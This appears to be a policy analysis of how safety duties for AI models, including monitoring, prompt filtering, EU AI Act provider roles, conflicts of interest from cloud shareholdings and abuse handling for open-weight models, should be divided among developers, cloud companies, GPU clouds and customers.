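Opt-outs protect hospitals and banks that handle confidential records, but the customers with the most bargaining power may also get the least monitoring. One compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers and the three largest cloud companies. It keeps monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can also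 hold the encryption keys and choose fully automatic review. The scheme's safety depends partly on whether a customer can delete the records before anyone checks them.

The model provider can still influence how the cloud company monitors its model. When Claude Fable 5 reached AWS's Bedrock in June, customers had to let AWS share data with Anthropic. Google had the same requirement in August. By November, however, AWS said it did not share stored prompts or replies with model providers. AWS's storage rule for OpenAI's closed models also does not cover several of OpenAI's open-weight models, although AWS runs both on its own machines.

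A managed service can also withdraw one model and leave the rest running. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June to comply with the US order on foreign nationals, it asked AWS to revoke all access to them on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that other Bedrock models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected. A GPU cloud could have withdrawn only those models if it knew which model each machine was running.

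A cloud company that sees the prompts is not necessarily a good judge of every reply. If the health insurer's chatbot ran on Bedrock, AWS's software might detect a request for help with a cyberattack, but the insurer would still be better placed to notice a wrong dose in the chatbot's reply.

### Host, model provider or application provider?

The EU AI Act is unclear about which role a managed model service has. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the provider of a general-purpose model is normally the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A developer that uploads a model to another company's online repository remains its provider. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that offers Claude under Anthropic's name is probably not Claude's provider, but Google is Gemini's provider.

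A cloud company or customer that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original's training computing, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Performing that many operations would take about 1,070 H100s 90 days, far more computing than most fine-tuning needs.

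Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, find that no other label fits well. The Act's duties for distributors mainly concern finished AI systems, while these services mostly distribute models. A cloud company also could not perform many of a model provider's duties, such as documenting training it did not carry out. Article 25 covers suppliers to high-risk applications, but not necessarily the operator of a platform that distributes a supplier's model. Amazon and Microsoft, which run such platforms, supported the project behind the paper.

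The German cloud company IONOS offers open-weight models through its own interface and under its own name. In *European Union AI Act*, IONOS concludes that this makes it the provider of an AI system, while the developers remain the providers of the models. It therefore accepts a duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. IONOS does not check whether the developers' documentation is complete.

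This seems the most sensible reading for a service that runs the model itself, but it is one company's interpretation. On that reading, the service resembles an application provider with a very general product. EU law's protection for hosts fits such a service poorly, because it covers information that customers supply, whereas the service's own machines produce the replies.

A cloud company may also choose how closely it examines the models it offers. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not the Anthropic and Hugging Face models in the same catalogue. Meyers and colleagues think a platform's duties should depend partly on how much it selects and supervises its models, so a simple repository would have fewer duties than a commercial service.

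### Clouds that own shares in developers

Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so any of these investors could lose much more than rent by suspending service to the developer it backs.

Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion (the figures are invented). If suspending a suspicious training run would reduce the developer's value by 4%, the cloud company would lose $2 billion on its shares, as well as the rent for the computers. It would therefore have a strong reason to accept a doubtful explanation from the developer. A GPU cloud that owned no shares in the developer would lose only the rent, although that could also be a large sum.

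The conflict is most serious where the cloud company has to use its judgement. A fixed reporting threshold therefore leaves less room for favouritism than a duty to report "suspicious" customers, and an auditor can check compliance against the company's bills. A regulator could also require cloud companies to disclose their shareholdings in large customers, and have someone other than the cloud company investigate any mismatch between those customers' bills and the training runs they declare.

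### Open-weight models on rented chips

When a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the model's maker cannot withdraw it, and neither the maker nor the GPU cloud can normally see the prompts.

The best open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its ability index. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, according to SiliconANGLE. The gap delays some dangers, because a new ability may appear first in a model whose provider can monitor its use. It protects much less against fraud, because writing a convincing false invoice does not require the best model.

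Size-based duties don't cover small jobs, even harmful ones, because they depend on how much computing a customer uses rather than what the customer does with it. Suppose a fraudster rents one server with eight H100s. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the server would need about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations. Its chips have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the limit in the US export rule of November 2026.

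Yet the fraudster could do a lot of harm with the server. If a model needs 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token message, the server could in theory generate 16 messages a second, or nearly 1.4 million a day. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could generate 138,000 fraudulent emails a day. Training thresholds would not apply, because the fraudster would not be training a model.

The remaining measures do not depend on size. Besides light identity checks and record keeping, the GPU cloud can give victims and the police a way to report abuse, and keep someone available who can quickly block a server's network connection. If the evidence supports the report, it can close the account. These measures can shorten the fraud, though they will not catch a careful fraudster on the first day.

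A cloud company may monitor a model closely in one product and not at all in another. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic checks on prompts and replies when customers run their own versions of Amazon's Nova models through a managed service. A customer who installs an open-weight model on an ordinary rented machine can avoid such checks.

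### Duties by function

These cases suggest that a company should take on the duties attached to each function it performs, and that someone outside the company should carry out any check it would otherwise perform on itself. The main functions would be supplying machines, training or substantially changing a model, running it, and offering it for a particular use.

CoSAI already separates the company that supplies the computing platform from the one that serves the model and the one that trains it. Its framework is less consistent about monitoring. CoSAI expects the company serving a model to monitor the outputs, but one table in the framework makes the model provider accountable for filtering content and gives the cloud company only a supporting role. On Bedrock, the model provider would then be accountable for filtering prompts it cannot see. Under the functional rule, AWS would be accountable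 for running the filters, and the model provider for telling AWS which weaknesses to look for.

| Function | Main duties | Developer in its own datacentre | Managed model service | Open-weight model on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying machines | Customer checks, usage records, physical security, shutdown | The developer, with an outside auditor | The cloud company | The GPU cloud |
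| Training or substantially changing the model | Dangerous-capability tests, refusal training, training-run reports | The developer | The model provider, or whoever substantially changes the model | The original developer for its release; the customer for substantial changes |
| Running the model | Weight security where needed, prompt filters, abuse monitoring | The developer | The cloud company | The customer |
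| Offering it for a use | Checks suited to the product, human oversight | The developer or its business customers | The cloud company's customer | The customer |

When a developer has its own datacentres, the rule assigns it every infrastructure duty and requires an auditor to confirm the size of its training runs. The rule would have to treat companies under common control as one. Otherwise, a developer could move its datacentres into a subsidiary and present the subsidiary as an independent check. The rule would also have to set the size of shareholding that disqualifies a cloud company from checking a developer.

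The rule works best for managed model services, because it requires monitoring from the company that can see the prompts, whatever its label under the AI Act. The rule is harder to apply to fine-tuning, where the customer may supply the examples while the cloud company's machines adjust the weights, so both have helped to change the model. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the change. Meyers and colleagues warn that fixed roles can become outdated, and want every company in the chain to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. That duty could be added to every function in the table.

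When a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the rule makes the customer responsible for filtering prompts and preventing misuse. An honest hospital could do this, but a fraudster will not. Transferring those duties to the GPU cloud would be a mistake, because the provider would have to read every customer's work to perform them. The GPU cloud's own duties would be to know who rented the server, keep the records and disconnect the server promptly when someone produces good evidence of fraud.
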